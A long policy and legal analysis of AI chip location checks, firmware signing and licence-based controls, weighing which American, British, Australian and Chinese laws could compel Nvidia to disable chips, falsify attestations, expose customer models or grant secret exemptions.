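*Tracking AI Chips*, a detailed assessment published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that location checks are feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would help BIS by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also says that the checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to.

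CSET found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the GPU and times its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after 4 milliseconds proves that whatever signed it is within 600 kilometres. A slow network can make a GPU look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

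According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and the method cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia would therefore pass every check.

The check also depends on the identity key staying inside the GPU. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract it. A computer in Malaysia with the copied key could then answer the check in place of a GPU in China. They propose recognising each GPU by its physical quirks. In small tests, they matched up to 100% of GPUs correctly.

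CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and ping-based checks. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, one of the researchers told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. CSET still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious results.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, put the cost of a software-only system at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers might reduce this. Even the highest figure is modest relative to the scale of the smuggling. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so running the most expensive version for two years would cost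 about $56 per smuggled chip, whether or not the system caught it.

CSET recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, and that a BIS-certified third party run the servers.

### What a government could force today

A government that can compel Nvidia could already make it disable listed GPUs, issue a false attestation or location result, or expose a customer's data. It could not stop GPUs by withholding licences, because GPUs don't need licences to run. The location checks are the only control from which it could secretly exempt GPUs.

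Nvidia has announced no plans to do any of these things and says its GPUs contain no kill switches or backdoors. That may be true of the firmware it ships now, but the start-up check verifies only who signed the firmware, so it would not stop Nvidia from adding such a feature if a government ordered it to.

### Disabling a list of chips

Suppose a government wants to stop GPUs that smugglers have diverted, or those of a country it has just sanctioned.

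1. It gives Nvidia a list of serial numbers and orders an update that disables those chips.
2. Nvidia writes firmware that compares the GPU's own number with the list, and signs it.
3. Data centres install the firmware as a routine update. The signature is valid, so every GPU accepts it.
4. GPUs on the list stop working. The rest carry on as before.

In the Apple case, the special software would have run only on Farook's phone. Nvidia, by contrast, could send everyone the same file, and only the chips whose numbers were listed in it would stop working. The signature covers the list, so an owner could not remove a chip's number from it.

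Reinstalling older firmware might not restore the chip either. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that some Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier when customers use Nvidia's confidential mode. Such blocks stop attackers from reinstalling versions with known flaws. If Nvidia blocked downgrades from the disabling firmware, the owner would need a new signed version from Nvidia to use the chip again.

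The owners of the disabled GPUs would notice immediately. Researchers who took the firmware apart might find the list before then.

Such an update works only if someone installs it. Smugglers who heard about it could keep their old firmware, though they would miss later fixes. A lawful customer would probably install it without suspicion, so the method is better suited to surprising a country that buys its GPUs openly than to stopping smugglers.

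### Refusing to renew licences

If future chips needed licences to run, a government could disable them by ordering the issuer to stop signing licences. This would not require installing anything on the chips, so owners could not prevent it by keeping old firmware.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips on 30-day licences, whose expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. About 333 licences run out each day. Each chip keeps working until its own licence expires and then stops:

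| Days after the refusal | Chips stopped | Chips still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 9,667 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0 |

The damage could come sooner than the table suggests, because large AI jobs need many chips working together. Data centres often group GPUs in servers of eight. If expiry dates fell at random within each server, then after three days, with a tenth of all chips stopped, about 57% of servers (1 − 0.9⁸) would have lost at least one chip. The operator could avoid this by giving all the chips in a server the same expiry date.

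The shorter the licence, the more power the issuer has. With one-year licences, a refusal to renew would take six months to stop half the chips, which leaves time for a court case or a diplomatic settlement. With one-day licences, all the chips would stop within a day, but they would also stop if the issuer's computers broke down. If a verifier had to approve every job, the chips could start no new work once it refused.

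If a licence limits the amount of computation instead of the time, the owner can go longer without a new licence by using the chip less. An allowance for 30 days of continuous work would last 60 days if the chip worked half the time, so the owner could save it for the most important jobs.

A gag order could hide the reason for a refusal, but operators would notice the first missed renewals within a day and know whom to blame. This makes refusal the most visible of the five acts.

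### A false attestation or location result

Nvidia's checking services can give a false result without any change to the chip. A government that wants to stop customers from using certain GPUs could order Nvidia to revoke their certificates. The GPUs would still work, but their attestations would fail. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises customers in this position to stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

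A cautious customer might follow that advice. In confidential mode, which keeps a customer's data secret even from the cloud company, the customer would find it hard to do anything else, since the GPU runs programs only after it passes attestation. The customer would see the failure but might take it for an ordinary fault.

A government might instead want altered firmware to pass attestation. It could order Nvidia to return a false verdict for certain GPUs, which Nvidia could single out because it says its attestation service receives each GPU's unique identity and the customer's internet address. A customer who also ran the check locally would discover the discrepancy. To make both checks pass, Nvidia would have to sign a false reference value, declaring the altered firmware genuine.

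Nvidia runs its attestation service in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects the service from intruders. The enclave gives no protection against a government order to Nvidia, because Nvidia decides what software runs there.

In a location check, the GPU signs its reply, but the server measures how long the reply took. Whoever runs the server can record 4 milliseconds instead of 20, making the GPU appear 2,400 kilometres closer while its signature remains valid. If a third party ran the servers, as CSET recommends, a government would have to compel that company instead of Nvidia. That would not help much against the US government, which would also certify the company. A foreign customer or government would have better evidence if it could time replies with its own server.

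### Firmware that exposes a customer's model

Without confidential mode, a cloud company can generally access the data on the machines it rents out, so a government that wants a customer's AI model can order the company to copy it and doesn't need Nvidia's help.

Confidential mode blocks that route by encrypting everything that passes between the GPU and the customer's software on the main processor. The two sides agree on a key by the Diffie–Hellman method, and Nvidia's firmware picks the GPU's secret number. An order to Nvidia could work as follows:

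1. The government demands firmware that picks secret numbers it can predict.
2. Nvidia signs the firmware, along with a reference value so that attestation still succeeds.
3. The cloud company installs the update, and the GPU works normally.
4. An agent records the encrypted traffic inside the data centre, works out the keys and decrypts the model.

In the earlier example of forward secrecy, an agent who knew in advance that the server would pick 3 could compute the key from a recording of the customer's connection, even if the server later deleted the secret number.

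The government would also need access to the traffic, which requires the cloud company's cooperation or control of the building. A state with that much control may have other options. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. In Hopper systems with eight GPUs, traffic between the GPUs is not encrypted.

Almost nobody would notice the alteration just by using the firmware, since predictable numbers can look random. If Nvidia supplied the altered version to only one customer, its hash would differ from everyone else's, and a customer who compared hashes with others could notice and ask why. If Nvidia supplied it to everyone, probably only an expert who reverse-engineered the firmware would find the flaw, which would also endanger every other customer who used confidential mode.

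### A secret exemption

A government that limits computing may want to exempt its own intelligence agency or a favoured company. Under a licensing system, it could order the issuer to sign a licence with an enormous allowance and no expiry date. The favoured user's chips would accept the licence and run without limit, while all other chips remained restricted. If the government had a copy of the key used to sign licences, it could sign this one itself without the issuer knowing.

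Today the government could ask Nvidia to exempt a particular customer from the location checks or to report a false location for that customer's GPUs. American cloud companies are already exempt from the requirement, but Nvidia announced that exemption publicly.

An exemption is harder to discover than any of the other acts because it harms nobody directly. A company will complain if its chips stop working, but the user of an exempt chip has good reason to keep quiet. A public log of licences would help expose exemptions if chips rejected any licence missing from it, although companies and governments might object to revealing how much computing power they have.

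The other remedy is for chips to require signatures from several independent bodies on every licence, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests they could. If the United States and China each held a key and every licence needed both signatures, neither could secretly exempt its own laboratories. But either country could stop all the chips, including the other's, by refusing to sign.

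## Legal powers that could reach an AI chipmaker's keys

Most of the laws that might reach an AI chipmaker's keys were written for telephones, weapons factories or sanctions. American law matters most because Nvidia has its headquarters in California. It gives the government much clearer authority to stop a company from supplying software than to make it sign something. That difference will matter more if chips come to depend on licences that somebody has to keep signing.

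### The All Writs Act

A judge can use the All Writs Act only to support another order that the court has power to make. In the Apple case, that order was a search warrant. If the FBI had a warrant for data that a suspect was processing in a rented data centre, prosecutors could ask a judge to order Nvidia to sign firmware that exposed the data.

Under the All Writs Act, Nvidia would be in much the same position as Apple. Nobody else can sign Nvidia's firmware, so the government would have a good argument that it needed the company's help. The burden on Nvidia would depend on how much new code the order required. But the California and New York cases involving Apple left no binding ruling on whether the Act covers such an order, and no court has publicly used it to make a company hand over a signing key. A judge can seal the case, so an order could stay secret for as long as the court allowed.

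Disabling chips would need a different underlying order. Prosecutors can ask a court to order the forfeiture of smuggled GPUs, which would make them government property even if they are abroad. Prosecutors might then argue that Nvidia must disable the GPUs to stop smugglers using government property. This argument is weak, because forfeiture is meant to recover goods, and disabling a GPU in Shenzhen does not help recover it. If the White House wanted to disable GPUs to pressure a country that had bought them legally, there would be no court case for the Act to support.

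### Wiretap orders and Section 702

The Wiretap Act, which applies to criminal investigations, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) both let a judge order help from companies that are not telephone carriers. In 2003, the Ninth Circuit decided a case in which the FBI had used a car's built-in assistance system to listen to the people inside. The court held that the Wiretap Act covers a company that serves the target and is uniquely placed to help with the interception. It still ruled for the company that ran the system, because the eavesdropping disabled the driver's emergency service and the Act calls for minimal interference with a company's service.

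That ruling binds federal courts in California. It would help Nvidia resist an order to stop a customer's GPU, but not an order for firmware that leaks data while the GPU works normally. Against the second kind of order, Nvidia could argue that traffic between a GPU and the processor beside it is not a "communication" under the Act. A federal judge in Los Angeles accepted a similar argument in 2004 about the signals between a keyboard and its computer, though judges elsewhere have disagreed.

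Section 702 of FISA goes further, because the government does not need a judge's approval for each target. The government can direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The directive can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary", and the provider must protect its secrecy. A key is information, so the wording could cover handing over a key as well as signing with it, but no court has published a ruling on whether it does.

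In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider, which had covered telephone and internet companies and others with access to communications. The definition now also includes any other service provider with access to equipment that may be used to transmit or store communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The change followed secret court rulings that the old definition did not cover a certain company, which newspapers reported was a data centre. The Justice Department told senators it would apply the new wording only to companies of that type, but the statute contains no such limit.

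Nvidia rents out computing power and runs its own attestation service, so the 2024 wording probably covers it for the machines that run those services. It applies less clearly to GPUs that customers own. The government could argue that being able to update a GPU's firmware counts as access to equipment, and Nvidia could reply that the customer decides whether to install the update.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* described a debate over what a lapse means in practice. A chipmaker that received its first directive after June could argue that the government no longer had the power to issue it. Senator Mike Rounds wants to renew the law by attaching it to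 the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms.

Yahoo's experience suggests how the government might treat a company that resisted. In 2008 the government threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day for refusing directives under the law that preceded Section 702. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had written software to scan all its customers' incoming email in response to a classified demand. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report was accurate, Yahoo obeyed a secret order to write software for the government, which Apple refused to do when it received a public order.

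These surveillance laws only authorise collecting information, so the government could not use them to disable specific chips or exempt a favoured laboratory from restrictions.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I allows him to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets.

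The Defense Production Act plainly covers Nvidia, since it applies to any person the president finds capable of doing the work. Its definition of services includes any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or critical technology, and signing a GPU's firmware fits that description quite well. The Pentagon could probably order Nvidia to supply a routine signed update for the Pentagon's GPUs before serving other customers.

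It is much less clear that the Pentagon could order special firmware. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Nvidia signs firmware every day, but it does not sell firmware that disables other people's GPUs. The government could instead try an allocation directive, which under the same rules can forbid the use of selected items, and those might include a list of GPUs. However, a ban on people using the GPUs would not require Nvidia to switch them off.

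The Congressional Research Service says the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without hardship in the civilian market. The Act itself makes these findings a condition for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order to sign one file might not need them.

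The allocation power has been largely untested since the Korean War, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The main recent example is from April 2020, when the government used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

The Act offers little basis for forcing a company to hand over its keys. The 1950 version let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Act still lets the president obtain information needed to administer it, and President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. A key is information, but the government would struggle to explain why it needed a copy of one to administer a law about production.

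The Act has no general ban on companies disclosing the orders they receive. The government can classify a contract, but a company that receives an unclassified order can announce it and challenge it in court.

The DPA probably remains in force until 11 December under a temporary spending law. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, except for a few provisions such as the one protecting companies from lawsuits over what they do to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft stopgap spending law published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in August contained an extension, and the law that Congress then passed runs until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration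 was still using the Act in October to increase fuel production.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service says this could limit the president's discretion. But presidents declare national emergencies themselves and usually have dozens in force, so the new condition might not restrain them much.

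### The threats reported against Anthropic and Nvidia

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. The company would not let the military use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to drop the restrictions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If he refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the DPA.

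Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the same threat from its own sources. Anthropic confirmed it in a public statement, saying the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act "to force the safeguards’ removal".

A defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue in court that the Act speeds up production of commercially available goods, whereas Claude's military version was custom-built. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities could help either side. The courts never had to decide. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act by the end of the week, and it chose the supply-chain label instead. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with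 the Department of War*, wrote that a letter confirming the label had arrived on 4 March and that Anthropic would challenge the label in court.

The report about Nvidia is less certain. In November 2026 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to pressure Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). President Trump has said he "convinced" the board to reinstate Huang, but nobody has reported that he invoked the Act to do so.

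The DPA could not have required Huang's reinstatement. The Jerusalem Post pointed out in *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* that the Act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company. Its priority power also expressly excludes employment contracts. An unnamed official told the Post that the government could apply indirect pressure by using the Act to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would reduce its profits.

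The same method would work for keys. A president who could not lawfully demand Nvidia's signing key could threaten to fill its order book with military work until it agreed to sign something. A company that gave in would have no order to challenge, and the public might never learn of the threat. The Anthropic case suggests that officials are willing to make such threats. It also suggests that a company can refuse and publicise them, as Anthropic did, although the supply-chain label followed.

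### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He can then "direct and compel" or prohibit many kinds of dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

Presidents mostly use IEEPA to prohibit transactions. In October 2019 Adobe, which sells design software by subscription, announced that it would deactivate all its accounts in Venezuela to comply with American sanctions. It reversed the decision after the American government gave it a licence. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from sending software updates to American customers. Given these precedents, the president could forbid Nvidia to send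 new firmware to a sanctioned country.

An ordinary sanctions order forbidding Nvidia to sign firmware would do limited harm today, since a GPU keeps running on its old firmware. If future chips needed a newly signed licence every month, an order forbidding Nvidia to sign those licences would stop all the chips it covered within a month. The government would not have to compel Nvidia to sign anything.

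The government might claim that IEEPA also lets it compel Nvidia to disable GPUs that a foreign company owns. The GPUs are foreign property, and signing firmware for them could count as exercising a "right, power, or privilege" over them. This is the best textual argument in American law for compelling a signature that shuts chips down. But it would be a new use of a law whose other verbs mostly concern trade and payments. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the power to regulate imports under IEEPA does not include tariffs, which suggests it would read "direct and compel" with some caution.

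Nvidia's signing key is not foreign property, so IEEPA gives the president no obvious way to take it. A broad order would be hard to keep secret, since the president has to declare the emergency publicly and companies cannot obey sanctions they have not heard of. An order addressed only to Nvidia might stay secret for longer.

### Conditions on export licences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide who may receive American technology, including software, so its restrictions can affect devices already sold. When the department restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, Google needed permission to keep supplying Android updates for Huawei phones. Temporary licences allowed updates for existing phones until August 2020. The department could similarly require Nvidia to get a licence before sending firmware to particular customers abroad.

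The department's export agency, BIS, can also attach conditions to a licence. It could refuse to approve Nvidia's next shipment unless the GPUs reported their location, or unless Nvidia kept the ability to disable them. Such a condition would have the effect of a capability order, but Nvidia could legally decline the licence and give up the sale.

It would be much more unusual for a condition to require Nvidia to sign something for GPUs it has already sold, or to deposit a copy of its key with BIS. Congress gave BIS power over exports, and Nvidia could object that its signing key never leaves the country. But Nvidia might not want to sue, because the Act exempts most export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, and the company would still need licences from BIS afterwards.

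A company that wants to sell abroad may accept far-reaching licence conditions. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The Act forbids BIS to charge for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The text of both provisions gave the companies strong grounds to object, but they had little reason to do so because the deal opened a market.

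Licence terms can stay confidential, since the Act generally protects information about applications from release. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter. Nvidia received such letters in August 2022 and April 2025 and disclosed them in investor filings within days, because they affected large sales. Nvidia might not disclose a condition about its signing keys if the condition didn't reduce its revenue.

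### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace some of this bargaining with a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critical blog post, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips to have a "chip security mechanism" when they are exported or moved between or within foreign countries.

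The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site count, as do ping-based location checks. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so the bill does not itself require any change to a chip. Rehman objects that the deadline is too long and that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would let a dishonest customer prepare for them.

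The mechanism does not have to include a kill switch, because it only has to allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. An inspector or a location check can do that without being able to turn the chip off. The bill as introduced in May 2025 went further by telling officials to study ways of altering how illicitly acquired chips work. Those could include an off-switch, but the provision only asked for a study.

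The bill could still make it easier to demand later that chips be disabled. If the Commerce Department chose a firmware mechanism, Nvidia would have to maintain signed software on exported chips, and that software could identify chips in the wrong place. Anyone who wanted to disable those chips would already know which ones to target, and would need only a new signed update and the legal power to compel it. Audits would not put such software on the chips.

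Chip companies have opposed the bill. But according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically doable. Nvidia has also decided to make foreign neoclouds use its location software, which weakens any claim that tracking is impossible.

The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, and that China denounced the measures. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Rehman wrote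 in November that negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act and would probably release a final text in December.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Scott's support improves the Chip Security Act's chances, but the Act is not yet law.

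### Is a chipmaker a "telecommunications operator" in Britain?

The Home Secretary can give a technical capability notice only to a telecommunications operator. The 2016 Act's definition covers anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom, or who controls or provides a telecommunication system there. A service qualifies if it gives access to such a system or helps people create, manage or store communications. The Act also counts signals between two machines as communications.

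Nvidia probably meets this definition for its online services, including the one that collects reports from customers' GPUs. A company that only sold chips would have a better defence, since GPUs are made to perform calculations, not to transmit messages. But in 2024 Parliament extended the definition to companies that control or provide a foreign system that someone else uses to serve British customers. Nvidia also makes the switches that connect computers in data centres, so the government could argue that it provides part of such a system. Parliament was mainly concerned with internet companies that split their operations among subsidiaries, so a court might not apply the extension to an equipment supplier.

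If Nvidia is an operator, a notice could require it to be able to help with hacking warrants, which are for obtaining communications or other information. An AI model is information, so a notice could support a demand for signed firmware that exposed one. The power would not cover a demand to stop a GPU from working, because that would not obtain any information.

The notice would bar the company from disclosing it. If the notice were based only on hacking powers, Britain would have trouble enforcing it against Nvidia in California, but not against a British company such as Graphcore, an AI chip designer in Bristol owned by Japan's SoftBank.

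### Australia's broader list

Australian law is much easier to apply. Its list of designated communications providers includes foreign corporations that make or supply "data processing devices" for use in Australia. A GPU is a data processing device on any ordinary reading. The list also covers companies that supply or update software for computers likely to be connected to an Australian network. Nvidia is therefore almost certainly covered, even if it hires another company to make its chips.

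An assistance notice could require Nvidia to sign firmware for one suspect's GPU, by the same reasoning that applies to one suspect's phone. The ban on systemic weaknesses would almost certainly prevent Australia from taking Nvidia's main signing key. It would also rule out firmware that secretly weakened encryption for every customer using confidential mode.

The ban gives less protection against an order to disable chips, because it concerns weaknesses in electronic protection, and a GPU that fails to start does not expose anyone's data. The order would still have to serve a criminal investigation, be proportionate and require a permitted kind of help, perhaps installing software. An order to disable GPUs that a suspect used for crime might pass these tests, but an order to disable every GPU in a foreign country would not. The Australian gag would also apply to Nvidia's staff.

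### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. People who obstruct the work can face detention.

The law plainly covers Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. It does not mention keys, signatures or software, but its wording is broad enough to include them, and it does not require a judge to approve the request. Huawei has disputed that reading. It gave American regulators an opinion in which Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, said the law did not let agencies order companies to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, answered that the opinion barely addressed whether a company could refuse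 in practice.

Clarke's objection seems right. A company that received an improper request would have to challenge an intelligence agency in courts that the Communist Party controls, without revealing the request to anyone. No public evidence shows that Chinese agencies have used the law to obtain a chip signing key, but outsiders would not expect to see any because of the secrecy rule.

The law would give China less control over Nvidia's keys. Nvidia's Chinese subsidiary and its employees in China have to obey it, but they could not hand over the firmware signing key or sign with it if Nvidia kept the key in the United States and gave nobody in China the power to use it. China also has a counterterrorism law that requires telecommunications and internet companies to help with decryption, but a company that only sells chips does not clearly belong to either group.

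### Each power against the three kinds of demand

In this table, "settled" means a statute's wording or a binding ruling gives a clear answer. "Arguable" means a government could argue that it has the power, but no court has decided the question for a chipmaker. Several governments have an arguable power to compel a chipmaker's signature, but none has a settled one.

| Power | Key surrender | Compelled signing | Capability order |
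|---|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act | Arguable, but weak | Arguable in support of a warrant | Settled: no, because the order must support a particular case |
| Wiretap Act and individual FISA orders | Arguable | Arguable for surveillance that does not interrupt the service | Settled: no general duty to prepare for later orders |
| Section 702 (expired, with collection continuing until March 2027) | Arguable from the word "information" | Arguable for surveillance only | Arguable while a directive lasts |
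| Defense Production Act | Arguable, but weak since the requisition power lapsed | Probably available for routine updates; arguable for special firmware | Arguable, though a company may refuse to supply what it does not make |
| IEEPA | Arguable, but weak | Settled that it can forbid supplying updates; arguable that it can compel a signature | Arguable, but weak |
| Export licences | Arguable as a condition, without precedent | Settled that BIS can restrict updates; arguable as a condition | Settled that BIS can set conditions; arguable how far they can go |
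| Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it | Not part of the duty to verify | Not part of the duty to verify | Yes, for a mechanism that detects diversion |
| British technical capability notice | Arguable, as one way to let officials remove protection | Arguable, for obtaining information only | Settled for telecommunications operators; arguable for a company that only sells chips |
| Australian notices | Almost certainly barred as a systemic weakness | Arguable, and strongest for a single target | Settled: yes, but not to build a way of removing electronic protection |
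| China's National Intelligence Law | Arguable from very broad wording; hard for a Chinese company to refuse | The same | The same |

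## Where the comparison with phones and email holds and where it fails

Lavabit, Apple and Telegram faced governments that wanted to read somebody's messages or files. A government that approaches Nvidia may instead want to find or disable chips, which may be in a foreign data centre that its agents cannot enter. These differences make compulsion easier in some ways and harder in others.

### Stopping computation instead of reading messages

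Of the demands a government might make of a chipmaker, a demand for firmware that exposes a customer's AI model most resembles the phone and email cases. The same surveillance laws and the same objections about other customers' security could apply.

American surveillance laws do not authorise an order to stop chips, because switching off a GPU collects no information. But the strongest objections to orders covering phones and email also apply less to chips. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia because a backdoor would expose every Telegram user's private messages, a risk that disabling a list of chips does not create. A court is therefore less likely to order chips stopped under existing law, but a legislature that wanted to authorise such orders would face fewer objections of principle.

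The government could also claim more urgency over chips than it could over Farook's phone. Farook was dead when the FBI wanted the phone opened, and it may have held nothing useful. A president who wanted chips stopped could tell a judge that a hostile army was using them that week, and judges rarely reject such claims.

### Foreign owners

In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that foreign organisations operating abroad cannot claim First Amendment rights, reasoning that foreigners outside American territory generally lack constitutional rights. If a US order disabled a Malaysian company's GPUs, the company could argue little except that no statute allowed the order.

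Ownership matters less in court than it might seem. Apple argued mostly on its own behalf, citing the burden on the company, its free-speech rights and the limits of the All Writs Act. Nvidia could make the same arguments no matter who owned the chips.

The larger difference is political. When Britain reportedly demanded access to Apple's users worldwide, American officials objected because Americans were affected. If Washington made a demand of Nvidia, the company could not turn to its own government for protection, and few American voters would object on behalf of a Chinese customer. Compulsion is therefore more likely to succeed when the hardware is foreign-owned, unless the owner's government is an ally that Washington wants to keep.

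### A few vendors that need export licences

Someone who distrusts one messaging app can easily install another, but buyers of AI chips have few alternatives. A CSET researcher told Tavenner that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for a single Nvidia model. Those figures date from 2025, but they show why owners could not quickly replace chips that Nvidia had disabled.

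An order still has to identify the right chips. The FBI already had Farook's phone, whereas a GPU may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Nvidia may not know the serial numbers of the chips that went to smugglers. Location checks would help identify them.

Nvidia also depends on the government's permission to sell. Apple could keep selling iPhones while it fought Magistrate Judge Pym's order, but Nvidia needs licences to export many of its advanced chips. Washington has already obtained a lot from Nvidia without any known order. In December 2025 Nvidia's location software was optional to install, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025). By July 2026, after pressure from Washington, Nvidia had reportedly cut its list of authorised customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check that buyers were genuine (Morales,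 *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, 2026). In November it made the location software mandatory for foreign neoclouds.

By then, Nvidia was also under political pressure. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) linked the push for new laws to a scandal involving the company. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang acknowledged under oath on 1 December that smuggling was a problem to combat and that advanced chip sales needed strong licensing rules.

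Of all the differences from the phone and email cases, export licences most improve the government's chances of compelling a vendor, but only when officials want to use them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had White House support in 2025 when it lobbied Congress to drop an earlier chip bill from the defence package.

Other governments can attach conditions too. In 2020, Nvidia needed China's approval to buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, said Nvidia's top lawyer had revealed that, to get this approval, the company secretly promised China not to move critical technology to the United States (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Moolenaar is a harsh critic of the company, and the condition he described did not concern keys. But if he is right, a buyer's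 government can also obtain concessions that stay secret for years.

### No outside firm to ask

An outside firm had a way to unlock Farook's phone, which the FBI already held, but no known company sells a way to stop 10,000 GPUs in a guarded building in another country. Intelligence agencies could try to hack the data centre or cut its power, but they would have to do this site by site, and the other country might treat it as an attack.

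This strengthens the government's claim that it needs the vendor's help, one of the three factors in the 1977 test. It also reduces the chance that a court could avoid a ruling, as Pym did.

The government does have an alternative for locating chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. Such a tracker can follow a crate, but not a chip that someone has unpacked and installed elsewhere.

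There is currently no workaround for disabling chips, but that may change. If governments begin to rely on controls in GPUs, firms that sell tools for breaking into phones will have a reason to look for flaws in those controls.

### Customers who can check firmware or buy elsewhere

Cloud companies buy GPUs by the thousand and employ security engineers, so they can check firmware in ways an iPhone owner cannot. They can reverse-engineer it or test it on a few machines before installing it on the rest.

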